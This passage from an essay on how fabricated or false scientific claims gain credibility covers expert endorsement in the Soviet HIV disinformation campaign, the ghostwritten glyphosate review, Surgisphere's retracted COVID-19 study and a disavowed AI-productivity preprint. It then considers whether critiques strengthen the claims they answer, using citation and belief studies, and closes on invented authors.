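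Danchev and colleagues come closest to testing whether the structure of a research community matters. They counted a claim about a drug's effect on a gene as replicated if experiments run by robots showed the drug changing the gene's activity in the same direction. Claims with the strongest support, from about seven papers on average, replicated 45.5% more often than expected by chance, compared with 19.0% for claims that mostly came from one paper. This is reassuring, because additional papers would have made little difference if missing negative results and shared errors had overwhelmed the literature.

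But when the same few scientists had written most of the papers supporting a claim, it was predicted to replicate about as often as a claim from a single paper, however many papers supported it. Papers that shared authors agreed 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers by separate teams. A small speciality is more likely to depend on a few people. But a large field can also have a dominant group, and the study did not look for fabrication.

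Corrections may also spread less well in small communities. Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, started from a model in which news of a retraction spreads mainly among people who already know the original finding. If few people know it, the news soon stops spreading. They compared 5,256 retracted papers with similar unretracted ones and found that highly cited papers generally lost a larger share of their expected citations after retraction. Papers with one to eight earlier citations lost a smaller share than those with more than 30, although the differences between neighbouring groups were not statistically significant. Citation counts measure how well known a paper is, which is only loosely related to the size of its field.

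A larger field can make policymakers easier to mislead. In Weatherall and colleagues' model, adding scientists always helped policymakers when the propagandist had to run experiments, because the honest results outnumbered the ones the propagandist selected. But when the propagandist could choose from everyone's results, and each policymaker still listened to the same number of scientists, a larger field often left policymakers worse informed because it produced more misleading results for the propagandist to pass on.

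## When respected experts vouch for false results

The policymakers in Weatherall and colleagues' model compare results from several scientists. Real policymakers and journalists rarely have time for that, so they often ask whether a respected expert takes a claim seriously.

### What an expert's word is worth

The reasoning is that if a competent expert takes a claim seriously, it must be credible. This is often a good guide, but it depends on three unstated assumptions, namely that the expert:

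1. saw the data behind the claim;
2. could have recognised invented data;
3. had no stake in whether people believed the claim.

Suppose an economist would praise 30% of genuine papers. If the economist inspects the raw data and would then praise only 3% of fabricated papers, praise multiplies the odds that a paper is genuine by 30/3 = 10. An economist who reads only the manuscript might praise 30% of fabricated papers too, in which case praise leaves the odds unchanged. Praise could even lower the odds if fabricated papers receive it more often, since people who invent data can choose cleaner and more striking results than real research usually gives. Praise based on a manuscript may still be good evidence that the question matters and the method makes sense.

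The philosopher John Hardwig gave the best-known reason for not expecting experts to inspect everything. His 1991 argument, which Rolin draws on in *Trust in Science*, is that gathering and analysing evidence often takes more time or money than any one scientist has. Teams therefore divide the work, and each member relies on the others' results. Hardwig thought this trust had to be at least partly blind, because much of modern science would be impossible if experts could vouch only for data they had inspected themselves.

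Other philosophers reply that trust need not be blind, because scientists can question a colleague, look at their past work and ask others about their honesty. Hardwig's defenders answer that scientists often have too little of this information. Either way, Hardwig's argument shows only that scientists must trust one another in general, which doesn't make any particular act of trust safe. It also applies mainly to people who share a project. A co-author may have to rely on a colleague's data, but a professor who praises a paper in a newspaper can easily add that they haven't seen the data.

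### Jakob Segal and the origin of HIV

In July 1983 *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet newspaper in New Delhi, printed a letter alleging that American scientists had created the AIDS virus at Fort Detrick, an army research centre in Maryland. The letter was attributed to an anonymous "well-known American scientist and anthropologist", who may never have existed. Geissler and Sprinkle, in *Disinformation squared* (2013), agree with earlier historians that it almost certainly came from the KGB, the Soviet security service. In September 1985 the KGB told its Bulgarian counterpart by telegram that it was working to persuade people abroad that AIDS had come from secret American weapons experiments (Douglas Selvage and Christopher Nehring, *Operation "Denver"*, Wilson Center).

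The story had no scientist to argue for it in detail until Jakob Segal, a retired biology professor in East Berlin, took it up in late 1985. He and his wife Lilli argued that HIV combined a human virus and a sheep virus and could not have arisen naturally. According to Segal, scientists at Fort Detrick built it in 1977 and tested it on prisoners, who carried it to New York after their release.

Segal had seen no evidence from Fort Detrick. He relied on published papers and took his information about the laboratory from a popular-science book. He was also poorly qualified to judge the papers, since he was neither a virologist nor a geneticist and had retired in 1971. He had long defended the ideas of Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist who suppressed genetics in the Soviet Union. Segal's central argument was that viruses cannot exchange genetic material in nature because they do not reproduce sexually,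 but researchers had observed them exchanging it in 1946. Stored blood samples also showed that HIV had infected people before anyone could have engineered it.

Benno Müller-Hill, a leading molecular biologist in West Germany, wrote to Segal that the evidence did not support his claim and that publicising it was irresponsible. Another West German professor provisionally accepted a chapter by Segal for a book on AIDS, then rejected it. In the late summer of 1986, the Segals' study appeared in a brochure at a summit of non-aligned countries in Harare, Zimbabwe. The journalists who reported on it could not have known what Müller-Hill had written, because these exchanges were private. A later version of the study ran to 50 pages and cited about 85 references from American and English journals.

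Geissler and Sprinkle describe a US State Department list that records the story appearing once worldwide in 1983, 13 times in 1985, 49 times in 1986 and 92 times in the first seven months of 1987. The counts do not show how much of the increase was due to Segal, because the Soviet press was promoting the story anyway. The KGB gave him some credit, telling the Bulgarians in 1987 that his articles and brochures had "attained great renown".

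In December 1985 Moscow Radio cited a second expert in support of the claim, reporting that John Seale, a London specialist in venereal disease, had concluded that the virus was artificial. Seale later explained in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine* that Soviet articles had led him to consider the idea seriously, so his opinion was not independent confirmation. He also thought that a Soviet laboratory could equally well have made the virus.

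Historians disagree about whether anyone directed Segal. Geissler and Sprinkle found no evidence that the Stasi, the East German security service, directed him, and they note that it had trouble even keeping track of him. Geissler was not neutral, having published a criticism of Segal's theory in East Germany in 1988. Selvage and Nehring leave the question open. A Stasi officer told the Bulgarians that his service had drawn Segal to the subject and hinted that it had helped distribute the brochure, but about 90% of the records of its foreign intelligence branch have disappeared. Segal's letters suggest that he sincerely believed his theory, since he sent it to experts who were likely to find its mistakes and was still defending it after East Germany had ceased to exist. Even if he was sincere, he had a stake in the theory, because he was a committed communist and wanted credit for a discovery.

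Virologists eventually settled the scientific question by tracing HIV to related viruses in African apes and monkeys. Two prominent Soviet scientists disavowed the story in the government newspaper *Izvestia* in October 1987, and in March 1992 the head of Russian foreign intelligence admitted that the KGB had fabricated the articles.

The claim kept circulating after the admission. In February 2018, the French edition of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, cited Segal's theory. In *Lessons From Operation "Denver," the KGB's Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, an interview in The MIT Press Reader, Selvage says that the South African president Thabo Mbeki and his health minister came to believe several conspiracy theories about AIDS, including this one. South Africa was slow to introduce effective treatment, and by one estimate the delay contributed to as many as 300,000 additional deaths.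 Nobody can say how many of these were due to the Fort Detrick story.

Writers about the campaign have also trusted insiders too readily. Many call it "Operation Infektion", a name that comes from the former Stasi officer Günter Bohnsack. Selvage and Nehring found that Bohnsack's office was not directly involved and that the name in the files is "Denver". Bohnsack and a colleague also boasted that their service had got the story into a bestselling novel by giving its author material. Geissler and Sprinkle checked the novel and found that a scientist in it says there are no signs that the virus escaped from a laboratory.

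### The glyphosate review

Segal wrote his own study, but the experts credited with a 2000 review of glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, apparently did not write theirs. The review, published in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, concluded that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". Its listed authors were Gary Williams, a pathologist at New York Medical College, and two toxicologists, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro. None of them worked for Monsanto.

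A lawsuit made internal Monsanto emails public in 2017. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) quotes one in which an employee suggested saving money on a new paper by writing it in-house. Outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak", the employee wrote, adding that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review the same way. In another email, according to TerraDaily, a Monsanto scientist asked whether "the team of people" who had worked on the review and another study could have Roundup clothing as a thank-you.

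It is still unclear how much of the review Monsanto's staff wrote. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, argues that the acknowledgements disclosed the company's role, and Williams's college said in 2017 that it had found "no evidence" that he broke its rule against ghostwriting. But in the passages Bayer quotes, the three outsiders thank Monsanto's scientists for discussions and scientific support, not for writing the text. The email is hard to explain if the outsiders wrote the review themselves.

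The named authors could inspect only part of the evidence. They based their conclusion about cancer on Monsanto's unpublished studies and left out other unpublished long-term animal studies that already existed. This does not prove the conclusion wrong, and the retraction notice takes no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer. The review is still an example of laundering, because its three named authors seemed independent. Readers would have relied on the same data less if Monsanto's employees had signed the review.

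Alexander Kaurov, a researcher in New Zealand, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, traced the review's influence in a paper published in September 2025. Neither is a toxicologist. They were studying ghostwriting, and Kaurov told AgFunderNews that the review was "just a random paper" (*Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic*). They found it among the 0.1% most cited articles on glyphosate. Web of Science had recorded 614 citations of the review by the time of its retraction.

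Kaurov and Oreskes found that researchers, policymakers and Wikipedia editors went on citing the review without criticism after 2017, despite the emails. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know quotes them as saying that public health agencies around the world did the same, in *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*. In the Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, Kaurov describes the review as "long treated as an independent, authoritative summary". The citations after 2017 do not show that any agency would have decided differently without the review.

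Kaurov and Oreskes wrote to the journal on 25 July 2025, and it published the retraction that November. The evidence had been available to lawyers and reporters for eight years. The editor, Martin van den Berg, told Retraction Watch that the retraction "could have been done as early as 2017", but that no one had complained to him directly before.

In July 2026 more than 60 toxicologists and other specialists called for the journal to reverse the retraction. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue that the notice identifies no scientific flaw, that the original paper disclosed its limited access to data, and that later panels with access to all the studies reached similar conclusions. The later panels' conclusions are good evidence about glyphosate but can't show who wrote the original paper.

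In their editorial, they also ask readers to trust experts, some of whom may have a stake. Two of the signatories list the chemical company Dow as their current or former employer. A third, Helmut Greim, is one of the scientists whose names the Monsanto employee suggested adding to the new paper, though the email does not show that he agreed. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports that the papers under investigation have authors who appear in the Monsanto documents.

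### Surgisphere's hospital data

On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of more than 96,000 patients. The study reported that the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine did not help people with COVID-19 and were associated with more deaths and serious heart rhythm problems. The result was bound to attract attention because President Trump had been promoting one of the drugs. MyJoyOnline reports that the World Health Organization and others halted trials.

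Three of the four authors were physicians at well-known institutions: Mandeep Mehra at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, Frank Ruschitzka at University Hospital Zurich and Amit Patel at the University of Utah. The fourth, Sapan Desai, had founded Surgisphere, the small Chicago company that supplied and analysed the data. Patient Care Online's *Lancet, NEJM Retract COVID-19 Studies After Surgisphere Fallout* (2020) notes that the authors who requested the retractions had not been directly involved in collecting the data. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had published another study, on common blood-pressure drugs, that used Surgisphere's data.

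Critics first asked where the patients had come from. In an open letter, which eventually had more than 180 signatories according to TCTMD's *COVID-19 Upset*, they questioned the data and asked for an independent check. The authors had refused to name the hospitals. CIDRAP's *Controversy over data in hydroxychloroquine COVID-19 study grows* quotes a researcher called Barnabas, who thought that patients might reasonably want privacy but that readers should at least know which hospitals took part. Most studies of this kind name their hospitals, and doctors from those hospitals are often among the authors, so outsiders can check the source of the data without access to patient records. The *Lancet* paper named no contributors, although a database covering 96,000 patients should have had many who could confirm their involvement.

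Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel then commissioned an independent review, with Desai's consent. Surgisphere declined to hand over the full dataset, its client contracts or a full audit report, saying this would breach confidentiality agreements, so the reviewers withdrew. Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) write in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* that they "can no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources". Both journals retracted their papers about two weeks after the *Lancet* study came out.

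According to the retraction notice, nobody outside Surgisphere could confirm the data, but the notice includes no finding that the company invented them. Either way, the famous names on the paper gave readers no evidence that the patients existed.

This case fits Hardwig's argument best. The three physicians could not have collected 96,000 records themselves, and they say they joined the project in good faith. But they could have protected themselves without visiting every hospital, by commissioning the same review before publication. Surgisphere's refusal would then have stopped the paper before anyone halted a trial because of it. Some trust is unavoidable in a collaboration this large, but the physicians relied on Surgisphere for more than they needed to.

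### A preprint on AI and materials discovery

Surgisphere's physicians put their names on the paper, whereas two prominent economists lent credibility to another study just by praising it. That study, a preprint posted in November 2024 by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was about an unnamed American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, Toner-Rodgers claimed that teams using an AI tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations. He also reported that the researchers enjoyed their work less.

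Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel Prize, and David Autor, both professors in the same department, praised the work. Autor told the *Wall Street Journal* that he was "floored", according to *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI's productivity benefits*. *Nature* and *The Atlantic* also covered the findings. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* reports that the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service cited the preprint, which had not been peer reviewed.

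What Acemoglu and Autor inspected is not public. A footnote in the preprint acknowledges them, but that could mean anything from a conversation to close supervision. They were certainly competent to judge the economics, but judging whether a laboratory could plausibly have produced those results also takes knowledge of materials science. *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted* was written by a physicist who is familiar with computational materials science but admits to knowing little about economics or research companies. Few people could have assessed the whole preprint, and because the company was anonymous, even they could not have asked it for confirmation.

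Acemoglu and Autor helped to expose the problem by taking their growing doubts to MIT, which began a confidential review in early February 2025. On 16 May the university announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The two economists said the same and asked people not to rely on the findings. They said they were speaking publicly because the paper was influencing discussions of AI even though no journal had published it.

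MIT did not say what was wrong with the data, citing student privacy laws, and it did not state that anyone had invented them. Outsiders therefore have to take the disavowal on trust, much as they took the praise, but they have better reasons to trust the disavowal. The university had conducted a formal review, and both it and the professors were admitting something embarrassing, so any interest they had would have been in staying silent.

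Toner-Rodgers did not withdraw the preprint when MIT told him to, but arXiv, the server that hosted it, later removed it. According to an editor's note from The Atlantic, arXiv did so because of doubts about the data and incomplete ethics approval. References to the preprint remained in other people's work. Acemoglu and Autor had described it as "discussed extensively in the literature on AI and science".

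### Planned and unplanned endorsement

| Claim | How experts came to vouch for it | From publication to retraction or disavowal | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US made HIV | Segal argued for it, and the KGB and Stasi promoted his work | 4 years | He had seen no direct evidence, lacked the expertise and had a stake |
| Roundup is safe | Monsanto apparently arranged for outsiders to sign | 25 years | The company behind the text had a stake that the bylines concealed |
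| Malaria drugs harm COVID-19 patients | Physicians joined a company's study | 2 weeks | They had not verified the source data |
| AI speeds up materials discovery | Economists praised a student's preprint | 6 months | They either had not seen the raw data or did not at first recognise the problem |

In a planned endorsement, the organiser chooses the experts and can keep looking until enough of them agree, so the number who agree is weak evidence for the claim. A refusal from a scientist like Müller-Hill does the organiser no harm if the audience never hears about it. An unplanned endorsement is usually more sincere and therefore more persuasive, but sincerity does not help an expert detect invented data.

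The distinction applies to each endorsement rather than to a whole case. Segal may have reached his conclusion on his own, in which case only its distribution was planned. In the Surgisphere case, Desai had a direct interest in the company's data, while his co-authors apparently believed they were doing ordinary research.

The two cases also call for different remedies. Disclosing who wrote and paid for the glyphosate review would have told readers most of what they needed to know. Disclosure would have done little about Surgisphere, since the paper already named the company and its founder. The useful protection in that case was access to the data, which some journals now require authors to deposit. Data access would not have exposed the ghostwriting, because genuine studies can support even a ghostwritten review.

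The two unplanned endorsements collapsed much sooner than the planned ones, perhaps partly because the experts had no plan to protect and could admit their mistake once they had doubts. But four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the *Lancet* study attracted unusual scrutiny because it affected treatment during a pandemic. All four cases were also exposed, while an expert who sincerely praises invented data in a field that gets little attention may never have a reason to recheck it.

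## Whether criticising a false claim strengthens it

Experts may give a false claim legitimacy by criticising it. Creationists have sought debates with well-known scientists partly because, whoever wins, they can say afterwards that a leading scientist debated them. If criticism generally has this effect, researchers who spot a fabricated paper might do better to ignore it.

### The argument against engaging

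The philosopher Neil Levy developed this argument to defend *no-platforming*, the practice of refusing people a chance to speak because of their views. *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position* (Levy, 2019) distinguishes first-order evidence, which bears directly on a claim, from *higher-order evidence*, which concerns how reliably people formed their beliefs and so how far a view deserves attention. Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill equally, and one calculates £34 each while the other calculates £36. The disagreement gives both a reason to doubt their arithmetic, even though neither has learned anything new about the prices.

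Levy's argument runs as follows:

1. When a selective venue invites a speaker, it picks that person out from many others, which is evidence that the speaker is competent and sincere.
2. The audience is therefore right to take the speaker's view more seriously.
3. If the view is false, this evidence is misleading.
4. Arguing against the view does not remove the evidence, because even a devastating reply leaves the fact of the invitation untouched.
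5. Organisers who have good reason to think a view false therefore have a reason to refuse it a platform, and sometimes this reason outweighs the value of open debate.

The more selective a platform is, the more credibility it gives a speaker. Speaking on a soapbox in Hyde Park adds none, a Netflix documentary adds a little, and a guest lecture at a university adds much more. The audience can discount an invitation if it learns that the speaker made a large donation or is related to the dean.

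The argument that criticism lends credibility to a false claim assumes that experts choose which claims to criticise partly on merit. Experts do ignore most nonsense, so a published critique suggests that the claim is not absurd. But they also criticise claims because many people believe them or because they could do harm.

Even if the premise holds, the effect of criticism on readers depends on whether they learn what the critics concluded. Suppose experts publicly assess 10% of the true claims in a field and 5% of the false ones. Hearing that experts are discussing a claim then doubles the odds that it is true. Suppose they also reject 90% of the false claims they assess and, by mistake, 30% of the true ones. Learning that they rejected the claim then multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.9, or one third. A reader who starts at 50% should move up to 67% after hearing only that there is a debate,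 but down to 40% after also hearing that the experts rejected the claim.

Levy is also writing about people who do not yet have a platform. A published paper already has one, and a critique can add little to the credibility it gained when the journal accepted it. His argument is therefore most persuasive for claims that no reputable outlet has published, such as a rumour or an unread preprint.

### The case for answering

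Refusing to answer a false claim in public is also risky, because readers may assume that specialists accept it. Müller-Hill's private criticism of Jakob Segal's theory about HIV, for example, did not help the journalists who later reported it. Readers may be just as unaware of complaints to editors. The Scientist's *Integrity concerns fail to slow citation of problematic papers* describes 172 papers that critics reported to journals in 2019. Where editors acted, their notices appeared an average of five years after the papers. The trials in the papers examined had more than 10,000 citations in total.

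Science is also supposed to correct itself through open dispute. *Replication marketplaces would help science to become more self-correcting* lists published commentaries and independent replications among the mechanisms people rely on for this. When critics keep contrary results to themselves, a false claim looks better supported than it is, as in Nissen and colleagues' model.

Refusing to debate a view can become higher-order evidence for it. A reader of Levy's essay pointed out that excluded speakers often present themselves as dissidents telling forbidden truths, and Levy agreed that this is a real risk. He thinks it is partly an empirical question whether debating a view or refusing to debate it gives it more legitimacy, and that the answer might vary by issue.

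### Three critiques of the Hawthorne effect

The *Hawthorne effect* is the idea that people change their behaviour when they know someone is observing them. The name comes from studies in the 1920s and 1930s at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant, where workers supposedly became more productive whether the lighting got brighter or dimmer. To find out how researchers respond to criticism of this idea, Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, examined 613 articles that cited one of three critiques.

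Franke and Kaul (1978) were the first to analyse the Hawthorne data statistically. They did not test for the Hawthorne effect, but agreed with earlier critics who had called it erroneous or misleading. Jones (1992) tested for it in data from the plant's relay assembly room and found "slender or no evidence". Wickström and Bendix (2000) argued that the original studies had not adequately demonstrated the effect and that the term was too vague to be useful.

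Letrud and Hernes classified the citing articles separately, then compared results and counted an article as neutral if they could not agree. They also recorded citation diversion, which here meant citing a critique as support for the effect.

| Critique | Citing articles | Affirmed the effect | Neutral | Rejected it | Cited the critique as support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franke and Kaul | 277 | 197 | 63 | 17 | 189 |
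| Jones | 140 | 103 | 19 | 18 | 60 |
| Wickström and Bendix | 196 | 168 | 23 | 5 | 155 |
| Total | 613 | 468 | 105 | 40 | 404 |

Seventy-six percent of the articles affirmed the effect, and fewer than 7% rejected it. Two-thirds cited a critique as support for the idea it criticised. The most likely explanation is that many authors had not read the critique or had misunderstood it.

Critics of a popular idea are also at a disadvantage. Some readers accept a critique and repeat it, some cite it while defending the idea, and some mistake it for support. Letrud and Hernes point out that if these groups are equally large, citations affirming the idea will outnumber those rejecting it by two to one.

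Some of the 404 diversions are milder than others. Most authors cited a critique while discussing how to avoid the Hawthorne effect in their own studies. A handful cited one only to explain what they meant by the term, and Letrud and Hernes counted these too. Jones's conclusion covers only one room in one factory, so a reader could accept it and still believe that people elsewhere behave differently under observation, but should not cite Jones as evidence for that belief.

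The main caveat, which Letrud and Hernes raise themselves, is that researchers who find a critique convincing may stop mentioning the Hawthorne effect and so have no reason to cite the critique. They could even be the majority of its readers. Newcomers to the published literature would still get the impression that the effect is well established, so Letrud and Hernes suspect that the critiques may have increased the number of papers affirming it.

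Their counts can't confirm that suspicion, because they don't show how the 468 articles would have read if nobody had written the critiques. Most of the authors probably wanted a reference for an idea they already accepted, and would have found another one otherwise. If so, the critiques did not weaken the claim in print, but they did little to strengthen it beyond giving those authors a respectable source to misuse.

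### Prominent papers attract criticism

Papers that receive formal criticism are cited more than papers that don't. Radicchi (2012), in *In science "there is no bad publicity"*, compared papers with and without published comments in 13 journals and similar outlets. In *Physical Review Letters*, only 3% of papers had received a comment, but five of the 16 most cited had. In *Physical Review D*, a paper with a comment was three times as likely as the average paper to be among the most cited 5%.

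Radicchi suspected that criticism attracts citations and that prominent papers attract criticism, but could not separate the two effects because comments usually appear too soon after a paper to compare its citations before and after. In four of the journals, the average delay between paper and comment was between 8 and 18 months.

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, came closer to separating the effect of criticism from the effect of a paper's existing prominence. They collected more than 3,000 critical letters from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and several physics journals. They paired each criticised paper with an uncriticised one from the same journal, field and period that had nearly the same number of citations when the letter appeared. They then compared how fast the two papers' citations grew over the next three years.

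Citation growth did not differ significantly between criticised and uncriticised papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* or *Physical Review Letters*. In the more specialised *Physical Review* journals, criticised papers gained slightly more citations, but Chen and colleagues doubt that this result would hold under a stricter test. Selection in which papers get criticised therefore seems to explain most of the extra citations in Radicchi's data.

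The study may understate how effective criticism is, for two reasons. Chen and colleagues left out papers that journals later retracted, so they missed the criticisms with the greatest consequences. They also judged only 65% of a sample of the *PNAS* letters to be valid instances of criticism, and the rest would dilute any effect.

The simplest explanation for the lack of effect is that few people see the letters. In the early years after a letter appeared, only about 10% of the papers citing its target in the three general journals also cited the letter, and about 15% did so in the physics journals. Both shares later fell. The papers that cited both tended to be closest in subject to the criticised work, so the warning was least likely to reach readers outside that subject, who most needed it.

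A 2011 study by Banobi and colleagues found a similar pattern in seven fisheries papers from *Nature* and *Science*. According to F1000's *Rebut this* (2011), the seven papers had 2,982 citations and their 24 rebuttals had 323. Per paper and per year, the originals received 17 times as many citations as the rebuttals. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Something Fishy Going On?* (2011) reports that only 5% of the citations to the originals were critical, and that papers citing a rebuttal were generally neutral about the original. Citations of the originals did not fall after the rebuttals appeared. But with only seven papers and no matched comparison, the study can't show whether citations would have risen without the rebuttals.

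Researchers can also cite a criticised paper without endorsing the criticised claim. In 2006 Worm and colleagues projected in *Science* that all marine fisheries would collapse by 2048, and fisheries scientists published several rebuttals. *Citation patterns of a controversial and high-impact paper* (Branch, 2013) found that only 11% of 664 papers citing the 2006 paper mentioned the projection. The 2006 paper's citation count therefore greatly overstates the standing of its most disputed claim among researchers.

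### After a failed replication

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined 80 papers in psychology, economics and general science that three large projects had tried to replicate. By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had an average of 153 more citations than those that succeeded, or about 16 more a year. Later papers citing the failed ones seldom acknowledged the failure, even though a failed replication comes with new data and should be harder to dismiss than a letter.

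Some of the coverage exaggerated this result. A blog post that shares the paper's title, *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), notes that the press release described the papers as cited "153 times more", as though 153 were a multiple. The post also quotes Carol Ting, who objects to sorting papers into replicable and nonreplicable by whether a single replication, which can fail by chance, reached statistical significance.

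Another reader wondered whether replicators tend to choose famous but doubtful papers, which would create a link between citations and failure to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy say they used these three projects because each had objective rules for selecting papers. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) still casts doubt on the link. It used data from 190 replication attempts and checks on statistical reporting, and found that citation counts were weak and inconsistent predictors of quality.

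The gap in citations existed before anyone published the replications, so it is weak evidence about the effect of criticism. A change in the gap afterwards would be better evidence, but it narrowed by only about one citation a year, which is within the margin of error.

*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) used a larger sample and did find a change. It compared the citations that 228 psychology papers received after failing to replicate with the number expected from each paper's earlier trend. The papers averaged 20.8 citations a year instead of the predicted 24.1, a decline of 14%, and the decline grew with time. Since some of the remaining citations mention the failure, favourable citations probably fell further.

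Clark and colleagues caution that other factors, such as related research or growing doubts about older methods in psychology, may have caused part of the decline. They also estimate that their approach needs about 100 papers to detect the immediate drop reliably. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had only 40 failures, so their study could easily have missed a drop of this size. Chen and colleagues might also have found an effect of critical letters if they had followed the papers for longer than three years. None of these studies provides good evidence that criticism increases a paper's citations.

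### What happens to belief

Citation counts leave out people who read a paper without citing it, but experiments can measure belief directly. In six experiments published in 2019, the psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch presented people with a science denier's arguments, for example against vaccination, with or without a rebuttal. The arguments damaged people's attitudes most when nobody rebutted them. Correcting the facts and exposing the denier's rhetorical techniques both helped, and Schmid and Betsch found no sign that rebuttals backfired. This supports answering a denier who already has an audience, but it doesn't settle Levy's question of whether to give a denier an audience at all.

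Eriksson and Simpson (2013), in *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings*, tested how the place of publication affects readers' belief in a finding. They asked 96 Americans to imagine a striking finding from a prestigious journal and a later report contradicting it. Participants then estimated, under four conditions, the probability that the original finding was correct.

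| Where the contradicting report appeared | Original authors silent | Original authors conceded |
|---|---|---|
| Low-ranked online journal | 79% | 42% |
| Same prestigious journal | 50% | 16% |

A second experiment, with 182 people, left out the description of the journals' prestige. The estimates again fell when the same journal published both papers, from 59% to 41% if the original authors stayed silent. However, participants in the other condition had read that the journal's editor rejected the contradicting report, which they could reasonably have taken as a sign that the report was weak.

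Neither experiment measured belief before the criticism, so neither could detect whether criticism increased it. A third did, by asking 73 people with at least a master's degree in a social science about a real study of wealth inequality. Their average confidence in the study started at 74%. It fell by 21 points when they heard that the same journal had published a critical replication, and by nine when a lower-ranked journal had. It fell by a further 11 to 14 points after they read the methods and results of both studies, regardless of which journal had published the replication. People relied on the journal's name when they knew little else, but the details of the criticism also persuaded them.

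These are small online studies of hypothetical or briefly described disputes, and people may behave differently when their own research depends on the claim. Researchers also disagree about how well corrections of scientific misinformation work in general. In *Reply to* (2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*), researchers defended the methods of their meta-analysis of such corrections against critics who maintain that corrections are effective.

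### Which replies carry the least risk

The safest place to reply to a false claim is in the journal that published it. Eriksson and Simpson's experiments support this, and Brewin adds that readers of the original are more likely to find a critique there. The *British Medical Journal* and *PLOS ONE*, for example, include a tab for responses with each online article. But many psychology journals restrict critiques or ask for new data, and only about 5% of articles in leading psychology and psychiatry journals receive a critique.

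If the original journal rejects a rebuttal, the critic still has reason to publish it elsewhere. In Banobi and colleagues' study, rebuttals in lower-impact journals did better than those in *Nature* and *Science*. The rebuttals in lower-impact journals were also much longer, averaging 7.2 pages compared with 1.7, and probably reached more specialists, so the choice of journal may not explain the difference.

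Wherever the reply appears, the original should link to it prominently, because a link from the reply to the original helps only people who have already found the criticism. Banobi's team called for publishers to link originals to replies, according to *Is science failing to self-police?* (2011), and Chen and colleagues suggest making these links as conspicuous as retraction notices. Both proposals are sensible given the evidence that few people see critiques, but none of these studies tested whether links change what readers cite or believe.

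A critique's title and abstract should state its verdict, because many citers read no further. None of the three Hawthorne critiques did this in its title. Franke and Kaul's title described the paper as a "first statistical interpretation", and the other two titles were questions, such as "Was There a Hawthorne Effect?" An author in a hurry could cite any of them as a source on the effect, whereas a title such as "No good evidence for a Hawthorne effect at Hawthorne" would be much harder to misuse. This too is an inference that nobody has tested directly. The exposure of bixonimania is consistent with it, since chatbots' answers improved after headlines called the disease fake.

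Critics should also avoid disputing a detail while leaving the central claim unchallenged. *The psychology of experimental psychologists* describes research on a supposed link between depression and a gene that affects the brain chemical serotonin. For about 20 years, researchers developed explanations of how the gene exerted its influence and what it interacted with, until a meta-analysis of 450 studies found no evidence of the link. Outsiders who see researchers argue only about how such a gene works will conclude that both sides believe the gene affects depression.

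Levy's argument is stronger for a claim that hardly anyone has seen. A comment attached to an obscure preprint warns the people who find it without publicising the claim to anyone else. A public debate with the preprint's author would expose more people to the claim, some of whom would remember only that an expert had thought it worth debating.

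## Invented authors and machine-written letters

Readers who cannot check a claim often look instead at its author's name, university and earlier work, all of which are easy to make up. An *invented author* is a named writer, usually with a biography, who does not exist. The bixonimania preprint's lead author is one example.

### Pseudonyms, ghostwriters and hoaxes

A pseudonym hides the name of a real person. The t-test, a widely used statistical method, comes from a 1908 paper by "Student", the pseudonym of William Gosset, who worked at the Guinness brewery. With a ghostwriter, the named author exists but someone else wrote the text, as apparently happened with the glyphosate review. A hoaxer may invent an author and plan to confess later, but until the confession, readers are no better off than with any other invented author.

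It is less clear what to call a name that covers a person working with AI. In *Jianwei Xun*, a 2025 Language Log post about a philosopher who turned out not to exist, Victor Mair argues that such a name is not a pseudonym because AI was involved. One reader replied that AI is a tool, so the person who used it is the author. Another mentioned Carmen Mola, a Spanish novelist who turned out to be three men when they collected a prize in 2021. The Spanish press still calls that name a pseudonym.

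A third reader proposed a more useful test, which distinguishes a false name from a false identity. A novelist's pen name misleads nobody about anything important, but a name that suggests a particular heritage or experience can make a text more persuasive. On this view, a pseudonym becomes an invented author once readers rely on a made-up life story. Whether a machine helped with the writing is a separate question, because people invented authors long before chatbots and anyone can sign a chatbot's text with their own name.

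### Argument and testimony

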